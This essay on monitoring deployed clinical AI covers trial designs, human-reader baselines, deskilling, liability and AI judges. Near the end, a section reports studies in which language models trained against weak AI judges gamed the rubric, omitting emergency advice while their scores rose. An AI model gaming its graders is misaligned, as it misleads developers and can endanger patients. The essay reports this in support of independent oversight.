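A single trial therefore can't replace later comparisons, but those comparisons don't always have to leave patients without a system. When a developer releases a major update, a hospital can randomly assign patients to the old version or the new one. Everyone then gets a system the hospital already considers acceptable, and it is uncertain which version is better. For low-risk uses such as SPARRA, a small permanent holdout set seems reasonable. For sepsis, a trial before adoption and randomised comparisons of later versions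 would be easier to defend.

### Comparisons that withhold less

A health service that can't install a system everywhere at once can compare the hospitals that have it with those still waiting. In a stepped-wedge trial, hospitals receive the system at different times, in random order. Chislett and colleagues cite a Welsh trial that used this design in primary care to assess a score for predicting emergency admissions.

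The following invented example has three groups of hospitals. In all three, the share of patients with a bad outcome is falling by one percentage point a quarter for reasons unrelated to the system, and the system lowers it by another two points.

| Hospitals | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 17%, with system | 16%, with system | 15%, with system |
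| Group B | 20% | 19% | 16%, with system | 15%, with system |
| Group C | 20% | 19% | 18% | 15%, with system |

If group A compared its first quarter with the average of the next three, it would credit the system with a fall of four points. Comparing it with hospitals still waiting in the second or third quarter gives the correct figure of two points. By the fourth quarter no hospital is waiting, so the design can't detect a later decline. It can still help evaluate an update if the health service staggers that too.

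Many systems create another comparison by issuing an alert only above a certain score. If the threshold is 30, a patient who scores 31 triggers an alert and one who scores 29 doesn't, although the two are probably almost equally ill. A sudden drop in bad outcomes just above the threshold would suggest that the alert helps. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, and it doesn't require the hospital to withhold any alert it would normally give.

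Suppose that 14% of patients with scores from 25 to 29 deteriorate, compared with 11% of those with scores from 30 to 34. Patients with higher scores should deteriorate more often, so the alert may be lowering the rate by more than three percentage points. But the hospital would need about 1,900 patients in each range to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference, and more to account for the rise in risk with score.

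The comparison fails if physicians can see the scores below the threshold, or if the hospital uses the same threshold for another decision, such as where to send a nurse. It also shows the alert's effect only on patients near the threshold. The alert might help a patient who scores 80 a lot, or not at all because her physician already knows she is very ill. This comparison can't show which, because all similar patients also get an alert.

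## Can human readers be kept as a baseline?

Control groups are hard to defend because some patients go without the system. A hospital can avoid this by giving every patient the system's answer and also having a physician make an independent reading, which is a diagnosis recorded without having seen the system's output. Independent readings suit scans and photographs best, because a second person can read an image at any time without the patient needing another procedure.

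### Where an independent reading can come from

The treating physician can provide the baseline reading herself if she looks at the scan and records a diagnosis before opening the system's output. The software has to lock this first diagnosis so that she can't revise it later. If a hospital stores only the final diagnosis, it can't repeat the dermatology experiment's count of how often physicians gave up a correct answer.

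Many breast screening programmes already use double reading. Two people read every mammogram, and if they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides, a step known as arbitration. Double reading provides an independent comparison only if the second reader doesn't know what the first one decided.

AI can also replace one of the two readers. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* examined this arrangement with 22 accredited readers from Britain's NHS programme, who read 6,000 examinations a year on average. Only one had used AI before, so the group had formed its reading habits without it. A similar group may be hard to recruit in ten years. Before they began, each reader also went through 100 training cases that showed the AI's decision and the true answer, so they already knew something about its mistakes.

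A cheaper option is blinded re-reading, in which someone later reads a random sample of images without knowing what the system decided. This reader can work at a hospital that doesn't use the system. The sample has to include both images the system flagged and images it cleared, because a reader who knows that every image was cleared is not blinded.

Small samples work badly when misses are rare. In the invented screening programme, one in 87 cleared patients had cancer, so 1,000 cleared patients would include about 12 missed cancers. In MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, fewer than two cancers per 1,000 women were found after a clear result, and some of those were probably invisible on the original mammogram.

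### What reading first costs and protects

Reading a scan before seeing the computer's marks seems to take radiologists longer, though the evidence is weak. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, radiologists who worked this way took about 78 seconds longer per case than without the computer's help. Those who saw the marks from the start saved about 11 seconds. Neither difference was statistically significant. If the 78-second estimate is right, a radiologist who reads 20 scans a day would need another 26 minutes.

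The larger drawback is that if a hospital wants an independent human reading of every image, it has to give up much of the reduction in workload from AI support. In MASAI, AI support reduced the radiologists' work mostly because many of the mammograms needed only one reader instead of two.

According to the meta-analysis, reading before seeing the AI's marks preserves radiologists' own diagnostic skills, since nobody can "unsee" marks that were there from the start. Eye-tracking gives some support to the second claim. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, readers with a reassuring AI result on the screen looked less often, and for less time, at the cases that contained cancer.

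But a physician may also look less carefully because she knows the AI's answer is coming. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a mammography experiment in which physicians detected less when they expected AI support. Locking the physician's first answer before she sees the system's output keeps the output from influencing it, but doesn't make her look as carefully as she would without a second check. Someone who re-reads a sample with no AI result to follow has less reason to be careless.

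### How a weaker reader can expose a stronger system

It may seem pointless to check a machine against a person who makes more mistakes. Suppose that a system misses 50 of 1,000 cancers and a human reader misses 150. If their errors are independent, meaning that the human is no more likely to miss a cancer because the system missed it, both will miss about 8:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 7.5

The other cells follow from that number.

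| | Human finds it | Human misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System finds it | 808 | 142 | 950 |
| System misses it | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The human reader makes three times as many errors as the system but still finds 42 of the 50 cancers the system missed. Each of those 42 cases also suggests that the image contained enough information for a diagnosis, so the human readings set a minimum on how much the system could improve.

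The human reader and the system disagree about 184 cancers. The human misses 142 of them (77%), and the system misses the other 42. A hospital that always trusted whichever reader had the better record would follow the system and miss those 42. To benefit from the human reading, it has to settle each disagreement with a further test or an expert panel.

Healthy patients greatly increase the number of investigations. At roughly the rate of cancer in MASAI, 1,000 cancers would come from about 150,000 women. If the human and the system each wrongly flag 1.5% of healthy women, again independently, the human will flag about 2,200 healthy women whom the system cleared, along with the 42 who have cancer. The hospital would have to investigate about 53 women to find each cancer the system missed.

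Once it has done so, it can also estimate the system's sensitivity. Of the 850 cancers that the human found, the system found 808, or 95%, which is its true sensitivity. A much worse reader who found only 500 of the cancers would give the same estimate, because the system would have found about 475 of those. A fall in sensitivity would also show up. At 90%, the system would miss about 85 of the 850 cancers instead of 42. The human reader doesn't need to be better than the system, as long as the two tend to miss different cancers.

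In practice, human readers and the system will miss some of the same tumours. A faint tumour is hard for anybody to see, and a system trained on physicians' labels may have learned to miss what they miss. In the next table, the total numbers of misses are the same, but more of them coincide.

| Cancers that both miss | Found only by the human | Found only by the system | System's apparent sensitivity |
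|---|---|---|---|
| 8, with independent errors | 42 | 142 | 95.0% |
| 20 | 30 | 130 | 96.5% |
| 30 | 20 | 120 | 97.6% |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

In the last row, the human still misses 150 cancers and disagrees with the system 100 times, but the human is wrong in every disagreement, so the system appears perfect. A hospital can't tell from the disagreements alone which row describes its situation, because cancers that both readers miss don't appear in either one's results. The hospital would need follow-up to find those cancers.

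In the dermatology experiment, physicians working alone did worse on the questions the model got wrong, but still answered about half of them correctly.

### Whether physicians keep the skill

These calculations assume that human readers stay competent while they work beside the system. Budzyń and colleagues produced the best-known evidence that readers may not. They studied colonoscopy, in which a physician passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

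Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial, and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

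On the days with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A hospital that compared those days with the days without AI would conclude that AI raised detection by 2.9 percentage points. But detection on the AI days was 3.1 points lower than in the months before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI if using it had made the endoscopists worse at the unaided examinations in the control group.

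Lost skill may not explain the whole fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. But the records gave no reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of cases, so the researchers couldn't fully check whether the two groups had come for similar reasons.

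Detection on the AI days was also below the earlier unaided rate, even though the paper cites a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. A change in the patients that lowered both later figures would explain this. The two centres with the highest starting rates also fell furthest, as would happen if their early results were partly due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

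A Norwegian trial examined the same question with a different design. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

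| Endoscopists | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on AI-free days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

Neither Norwegian group's unaided performance changed significantly. For the experienced endoscopists, though, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish decline. AI didn't improve their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced endoscopists did no more than 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. That phase also came an average of about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

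Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, and suggest that the loss may fade once AI is gone. But a hospital that wants a human baseline needs accurate unaided readings while the system is in use, as it was in Poland. If the loss does fade, giving readers regular periods without AI might restore the baseline, but none of these studies tested how long those periods would need to be.

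Evidence from Japan is more reassuring. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, unaided detection did not decline, although the endoscopists were using AI in the other rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 examined without it, but the matching was imperfect. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that the group without AI had 31 invasive cancers and the AI group had 16. They attribute the gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the patients, since tumours averaging two centimetres are hard to overlook.

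The largest recent study, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans Health Administration facilities. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. Patients benefited while the AI was available, but the study didn't measure the unaided skill of endoscopists at the facilities that had it. The other 97 facilities also provide a kind of human baseline, because their endoscopists had no AI device that could erode their skill.

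Together, the studies suggest that experienced endoscopists are unlikely to suffer a large and lasting loss of skill over a few years, but a smaller loss while AI is in use remains plausible. The studies all concern one procedure, in which the physician still steers the camera and searches the bowel wall. Physicians who only approve a system's reports would get much less practice. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

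A human baseline can still be useful after readers lose some skill. A reader who finds only half of the cancers can give the right figure for the system's sensitivity if the reader's errors are independent of the system's. But a reader who loses skill may keep finding the obvious cancers and stop finding the subtle ones, which the system is also most likely to miss. Their errors then coincide more often, and the system's estimated sensitivity rises even though the system hasn't improved.

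### Physicians who never learn to read unaided

Trainees who always work with AI may never acquire the skill that experienced physicians could lose. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, warns that such trainees may not be able to recognise when the AI is wrong, though it also says that there is no direct evidence of skill loss in that profession. An editorial that Calafiore describes says that trainees in colonoscopy could come to rely on AI, which would hide their weaknesses until it was removed.

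The little evidence available suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to others trained conventionally, and reported better quality measures in the later work of those who had used AI. But there were only six endoscopists, too few to separate the effect of the training from individual talent. The less experienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial started, so their results don't show what happens to someone who has used AI from the first day.

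A hospital could find out whether human readers can be kept as a baseline by testing trainees without the AI from time to time. The tests would also show which trainees could serve as independent readers later.

### How juries judge a physician who disagrees

An independent reader is useful only if she is willing to disagree with the machine. In 2019, Froomkin and colleagues predicted that malpractice law would discourage such disagreement. They called overriding a machine with a better record "a terrible malpractice risk" and expected insurers to be reluctant to allow it.

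Researchers have since tested part of this prediction on mock jurors, as Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Axios, 23 November). The article's main figures come from an experiment published in June 2025, which Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes in more detail. More than 1,300 members of the public read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologists were liable.

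A radiologist who is wrong fares much better if the AI was wrong too. In the brain-bleed case, 72.9% sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, compared with 50% when both had missed it and about 56% when the description didn't mention AI. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

Jurors were more lenient when they were told how often the AI was wrong. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from a half to a third if they learned how many of the scans the AI clears contain a bleed. Bettelheim reports that error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. A hospital can give a court such figures for its own patients only if it has measured them, so keeping an independent comparison could also help its physicians defend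 themselves.

These results support the prediction about overriding a machine, with some limits. The participants judged written summaries, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with one another. Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents. The experiment also doesn't test the earlier step in the 2019 argument, that courts will require hospitals to use AI.

More importantly, the radiologists in these cases had dismissed the AI's warning. Human readers are most valuable in the opposite case, when the AI finds no cancer but the physician suspects it. A physician who orders a biopsy despite the AI's all-clear risks an unnecessary procedure, but she is much less likely to be sued over a missed tumour. Fear of juries should therefore suppress the 42 valuable disagreements less than one might expect. Cost and deference are probably bigger threats to them. For example, an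 insurer might refuse to pay for a test that the AI's result suggests is unnecessary.

Fear of juries will probably make physicians accept more of the AI's warnings, including false ones. Michael Bernstein, who led the experiment, worries that they will order extra scans and examinations to protect themselves. Some of these would help settle whether the physician or the AI was right. But if a radiologist changes her report to match the AI before that is settled, the record will no longer show her own reading.

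A later experiment suggests that a radiologist could protect herself by recording her own reading of a scan before she sees the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes 282 mock jurors who considered the same case, in which a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's warning, nearly 75% thought she had failed in her duty of care. This fell to 53% when she had read it once before the warning and again afterwards. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) adds that the hypothetical patient received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse.

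So having radiologists lock in an independent reading before they see the AI's answer may also reduce legal risk. The experiment doesn't cover a harder case, in which the radiologist is right at first and then switches to the AI's wrong answer. Her locked reading would prove she had seen the bleed, and a jury might judge her more severely for abandoning it.

### What the law could require

*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Medical Protection, a professional body in Britain, has warned that doctors could face claims whether they reject an AI's advice or follow it. On 9 November 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

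Froomkin and colleagues rejected a rule that failing to use machine learning is never malpractice, because it would remove a reason to use systems that help patients. They were more sympathetic to a narrower rule that would require a physician to consult the machine but let her overrule it without liability unless she was grossly negligent. She would still be liable for failing to overrule it when she should have. They worried that physicians with this protection would overrule correct diagnoses too often.

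They prefer to define the standard of care as machine learning plus meaningful review by a physician. A patient couldn't win merely by showing that the physician had departed from the machine's answer, but the physician would have to show that her decision was reasonable. They concede that "meaningful" is vague and expect courts to work out the details case by case.

Because the standard is vague, a physician could study the system's output carefully, form a view and sign the report, and this might count as meaningful review without producing the independent reading that a baseline needs. To get that reading, the standard would also have to require her to record her own diagnosis before seeing the output.

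Froomkin and colleagues call their proposal the "least-worst solution" and acknowledge that it would be expensive. Hospitals would pay for the machine and keep paying the physicians, and some patients might no longer be able to afford care that a machine alone could have provided. The benefit also shrinks as the system improves. If the system missed only 10 of 1,000 cancers, the human reader would find 8 or 9 of those 10 and miss about 149 that the system had found. Froomkin and colleagues recognise this and say they can't tell whether physicians would correct enough errors to supply useful training data.

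### A smaller group of expert readers

They also suggest a cheaper option, in which a tax on medical machine learning would fund a corps of expert radiologists. These radiologists would monitor the systems' accuracy, create new training data, do research and respond to emergencies. They could work at the National Institutes of Health or in teaching hospitals. The article gives no size for the corps and warns that a government would find it hard to set one without a market for such experts.

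The earlier example gives a rough estimate of the work needed for monitoring alone. A 10% random sample of the 150,000 mammograms would contain about 100 cancers, of which the human readers would find 85. They could use these to estimate the system's 95% sensitivity to within about five percentage points. If each person read 6,000 mammograms a year, as NHS readers do, the sample would occupy two or three people, compared with 25 to read every mammogram. The hospital would also have to investigate about 220 healthy women in the sample whom the readers flagged and the system had cleared. Everyone else would get the same care as before, and nobody would go without the system.

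The same few people could monitor a much larger population, because precision depends on the size of the sample. But the sample, like a small control group, would reveal little about errors that affect only a small minority of patients.

Reading the sample would also keep the experts in practice. Froomkin and colleagues doubt that companies would maintain such a staff, partly because years can pass between new generations of scanners that require new training data. They also question whether good physicians would choose to shadow a machine instead of treating patients. A public corps would have the same trouble recruiting, and Froomkin and colleagues think its members should ideally be trained in both medicine and machine learning. Its first members could be today's radiologists, but their successors would need somewhere to learn to read scans without the machine.

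## Can other AI systems supply the comparison?

A hospital that can't afford enough human readers could compare its AI system with another AI system instead. The second system can read every scan cheaply, doesn't lose skill through lack of practice, and doesn't require withholding the first system from any patient. But it can reveal an error only if it doesn't make the same one.

### Two proposals from 2019

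Froomkin and colleagues considered two ways to keep several systems in use. One was to divide the population into groups, train a separate system on each group's records, and have the systems periodically exchange what they had learned. The exchange might expose a mistake that one system had learned from its own patients. But diagnostic systems usually become more accurate with more data, so dividing the records could mean worse care for everybody. The systems might also balance false alarms against missed cases differently, making it hard to tell which was better. Researchers can often avoid that problem by setting both systems to catch the same share of cases, as they did with the two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model.

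The other proposal was to give every system all the data but build or train each one differently. Froomkin and colleagues compare this to hurricane forecasting, in which meteorologists run several models and get the best forecasts by combining three or more. Unlike physicians, forecasters learn within days where the hurricane went, so they can work out which models to trust.

Froomkin and colleagues thought that differently built systems were perhaps the better option, but somewhat unlikely. Building a diagnostic system costs a lot and each extra diagnosis costs little, so the market tends to favour one large supplier. That supplier would have little reason to sell several systems that might contradict one another. Rivals would need access to the same data, and the law might have to make the data's owners license it on reasonable terms. Courts would also have to decide whether consulting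 one system is enough, and how a physician can choose between conflicting diagnoses without facing unreasonable liability. If one system proved consistently better than the rest, ethics and malpractice law might push every hospital to use only that one.

### Disagreement as a warning

A hospital can get a second opinion on an AI product without using a rival product. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, describe the Ensembled Monitoring Model, a set of programs built only to check another program. They used it to check a commercial product that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Because they couldn't see how the product worked, they trained five neural networks of different designs to do the same task, using 18,370 scans from a public competition. Each network gives its own yes-or-no answer, and the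 number that agree with the product's answer indicates how far a radiologist should trust it.

The researchers tested this on 2,919 scans with known diagnoses, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. Their published counts imply the following results.

| Product's answer | All five networks agreed | At least one network disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly reported a bleed | 632 | 151 |
| Correctly cleared the scan | 847 | 697 |
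| Reported a bleed that wasn't there | 21 | 39 |
| Missed a bleed | 117 | 415 |

The product was wrong about 592 scans, and at least one network disagreed with it on 454 of them (77%). That is a useful warning, given that it required no labels. But at least one network also disagreed with the product on 848 scans that it had got right. A radiologist who rechecked every scan with a disagreement would reread 45% of all scans, and the product would have been wrong about roughly one in three of those.

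Of the scans that the product and all five networks cleared, 12% still showed a bleed, but bleeds were unusually common in this sample. In a clinic where 5% of patients have one, the same error rates imply that just under 1% of unanimous all-clears would be wrong.

To limit the extra work, the researchers proposed treating an all-clear as doubtful only if all five networks disagreed with it. In a population where 30% of patients had a bleed, rechecking the doubtful scans improved the accuracy of the all-clears by 3.4% in relative terms, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. Where 5% had a bleed, the improvement was only 0.41% and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%. At the same 5% prevalence, warnings about scans where the product had reported a bleed improved the accuracy of those reports by 38%. So the warnings helped most when the product reported a bleed that wasn't there, an error physicians would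 probably have discovered anyway. These calculations assume that radiologists always read the rechecked scans correctly.

The scans that every system misread mostly showed very faint bleeds, or features that look like blood, such as calcium deposits. Fang and colleagues recognise that full agreement on a wrong answer could give a physician false confidence. They also don't know whether the product's developer trained it on the same public scans. If so, the networks were less independent of it than they appear.

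Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) also report in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that the monitor's performance differed by gender, age and racial group, probably because of gaps in the training data. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment. But the method still needs experts to supply correct diagnoses, because each task requires training a new set of networks.

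A hospital could also follow such signals over time. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports a trial run in which two commercial programs read past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts and software checked for changes in their outputs. The outputs stayed stable for most findings. Agreement between the programs and human readers rose at one trust, which could mean the programs had improved or the readers were deferring to them more.

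### Why agreement can hide errors

Suppose two systems each miss 100 of 1,000 cancers. If their errors are independent, they share 10 misses (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). The other rows of the table cover cases where they share more.

| Cancers both miss | Cancers both find | Agreement on the 1,000 cancers | First system's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 810 | 82% | 90 |
| 60 | 860 | 92% | 40 |
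| 100 | 900 | 100% | 0 |

Both systems have a sensitivity of 90% in every row. A hospital that saw agreement rise from 82% to 92% after an update might think this was good news, even though the number of cancers missed by both systems had risen from 10 to 60. This could happen if one developer started training on the other's data, or if both built their products on the same underlying model.

If errors really are independent, a hospital can estimate how many cancers both systems missed without following up the patients they cleared. Ecologists count fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. The hospital does a biopsy on everyone whom either system flags, and then calculates:

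total cancers ≈ found by the first × found by the second ÷ found by both

With 10 shared misses, this gives 900 × 900 ÷ 810 = 1,000, which is correct. With 60 shared misses, it gives 900 × 900 ÷ 860 ≈ 942. Together the two systems found 940 cancers, so the hospital would conclude that both had missed about two, when both had missed 60.

With three systems, the hospital can in principle do without biopsies. Three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, and the shares of patients with each pattern provide seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are how common the disease is and the sensitivity and specificity of each system. If the systems' errors are independent and each system does better than chance, the hospital can solve for all seven. But the calculation uses all seven numbers, leaving none to test whether the errors are independent. If the systems share errors, the calculation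 will usually still produce plausible estimates, which will tend to overstate the systems' accuracy.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of shared errors. It compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

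Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. If that holds for diagnostic systems, a second opinion from another AI will become less informative as both systems improve.

Kim's figures probably understate the difficulty for yes-or-no diagnoses, such as whether a scan shows a bleed. Two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong may still choose different answers, which alerts physicians to an error. But two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so comparing systems fails whenever they are all wrong about the same patient. In the brain-bleed study, all five networks repeated the product's mistake on 23% of the scans it got wrong.

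Newer results from outside medicine support the same conclusion. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same confident wrong answers to difficult science questions, but it compared them on only 46 questions, and not every result was statistically significant. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

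At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, so some other model had the correct answer for about five in six of the best model's errors. Voting discarded that information, but a person who investigated the disagreements could have used it. Investigating them would take a lot of work, because with 15 models at least one will probably also disagree on many questions that the best model gets right.

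Shared errors are a particular problem when one system's answers serve as the reference standard for another. Kim and colleagues found that a model used this way overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared errors as correct, and underrated more accurate ones. Suppose a hospital's old system is right about 90 patients in 100, and the hospital uses its answers to grade possible replacements. A perfect new system would score 90% and an exact copy of the old one would score 100%, so the hospital could reject a better system.

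### When one model grades another

Language models now write consultation notes and answer medical questions, and there is rarely a single correct text to compare their output with. Clinicians can't read all of that output, since one vendor's software alone drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. Developers therefore use AI judges, models that grade another model's output against written criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues reviewed the evidence on these judges in November 2026.

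The most worrying figure that Abou Mrad and colleagues report comes from Gershon and colleagues' 2026 study of a paediatric decision-support tool, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The AI judges in that study agreed with physicians when they rated safety on a graded scale. But when the researchers asked the judges only to pass or fail each answer, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

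When unsafe answers are rare, a judge that passes everything will still agree with physicians most of the time, so high overall agreement can conceal a judge's failure to catch unsafe answers. Adding judges doesn't necessarily help. In Gershon's study, panels of several models agreed with physicians no better than the best single judge did. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians.

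AI judges are especially poor at noticing what a text leaves out. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of consultation notes, each with one correct note and one containing a single error. They tested eight versions of an AI judge, which could check the notes against the consultation transcript. The judge scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

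In use, an AI judge is given only one note, which is harder to assess than a pair. Two versions gave a yes-or-no verdict on both accuracy and completeness. They flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the correct notes. Rewording the instructions or running the judge eight times did not make it usable. The researchers got better results by having a model first list every fact in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Even the most sensitive version of this method caught only 36.9% of the omissions, with false alarms on 6.2% of correct notes.

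Answers to patients' questions present the same problem. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) found that AI judges separated complete from incomplete answers at close to chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete ones, clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all the answers. Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time.

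Some AI judges do much better. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes one at the Mayo Clinic that agreed with physicians about whether an answer was correct in 93.4% of 1,285 exchanges with surgical patients. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of AI models agreed with expert panels more closely than a second human panel did, although the second panel rescored only 30 cases. AI judges can therefore be useful, but success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. Small changes to a judge can also alter its results. When Fox's team audited three commercial note-writing products, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

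### Scores that rise when quality doesn't

The risk grows when developers use a judge's scores to improve the system. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a note that omits a warning to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge doesn't check for such warnings, the note passes. If the developer then keeps whichever instructions earn the highest scores, or trains the model on those scores, such omissions may become more common.

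Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to answer medical questions. A fairly weak AI judge rewarded the model for each checklist item that its answer seemed to satisfy. A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers but played no part in the training. The weak judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's improved much less and then levelled off. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the items for which the model had just begun to earn credit from the weak judge, and this share rose to 65% by the end.

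A developer who watched only the training score would have seen it keep rising after real improvement had stalled. With a stronger judge, the two scores rose together, and the panel rejected 15% to 21% of the new credits. Even then, judges working without the checklist preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised a small model's score on a medical checklist from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers attribute much of the decline to adding up points for individual checklist items. If advice to call an ambulance and a reminder to drink fluids earn the same credit, the model can leave out the ambulance advice and make up the lost points with easier items. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters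 and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. Grouping related items, so that an answer earned credit only if it satisfied the whole group, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the original 54.1.

The two experiments show that another AI can expose the problem if developers keep that AI out of the training and give it different criteria. However, AI models did the grading in both experiments, and neither measured harm to patients.

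Scores can mislead a developer even when they are used only to choose a model's instructions, not to train it. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested instructions meant to stop models from giving overconfident answers. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that unsafe overconfidence fell by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI judge and by 13.1 according to a judge from another model family. The same instructions reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. The judge in that study flagged seven of eight answers that clinicians considered unsafe, but a safety score alone would not have revealed the lost diagnoses.

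### Keeping a check outside the loop

Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians regularly review a random sample of the outputs that an AI judge has passed, without knowing its verdict. Sending clinicians only uncertain or disputed cases can't replace this, because the judge doesn't refer errors it fails to detect. If a hospital uses disagreement between AI systems to flag possible errors, clinicians should also review a random sample of the cases on which the systems agree.

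The sample can be fairly small. If clinicians read 300 randomly chosen notes and find no serious error, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the notes the judge passed contain a serious error they would notice. But they may overlook some errors. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of planted errors, although they caught omissions about as often as other mistakes. If reviewers notice a third of serious errors, finding none in 300 notes rules out only a rate above about 3%. At a million notes a week, 30,000 could still contain a serious error.

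Random review shows how the current system is doing. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose testing changes to it separately, on cases not used in development. Clinicians who did not help build the judge or choose the new version would compare the outputs of the new and current versions without knowing which was which. The developer would set the standard for success in advance. Abou Mrad and colleagues also want a test in the clinic before release if harm is likely to be serious, widespread or hard to reverse.

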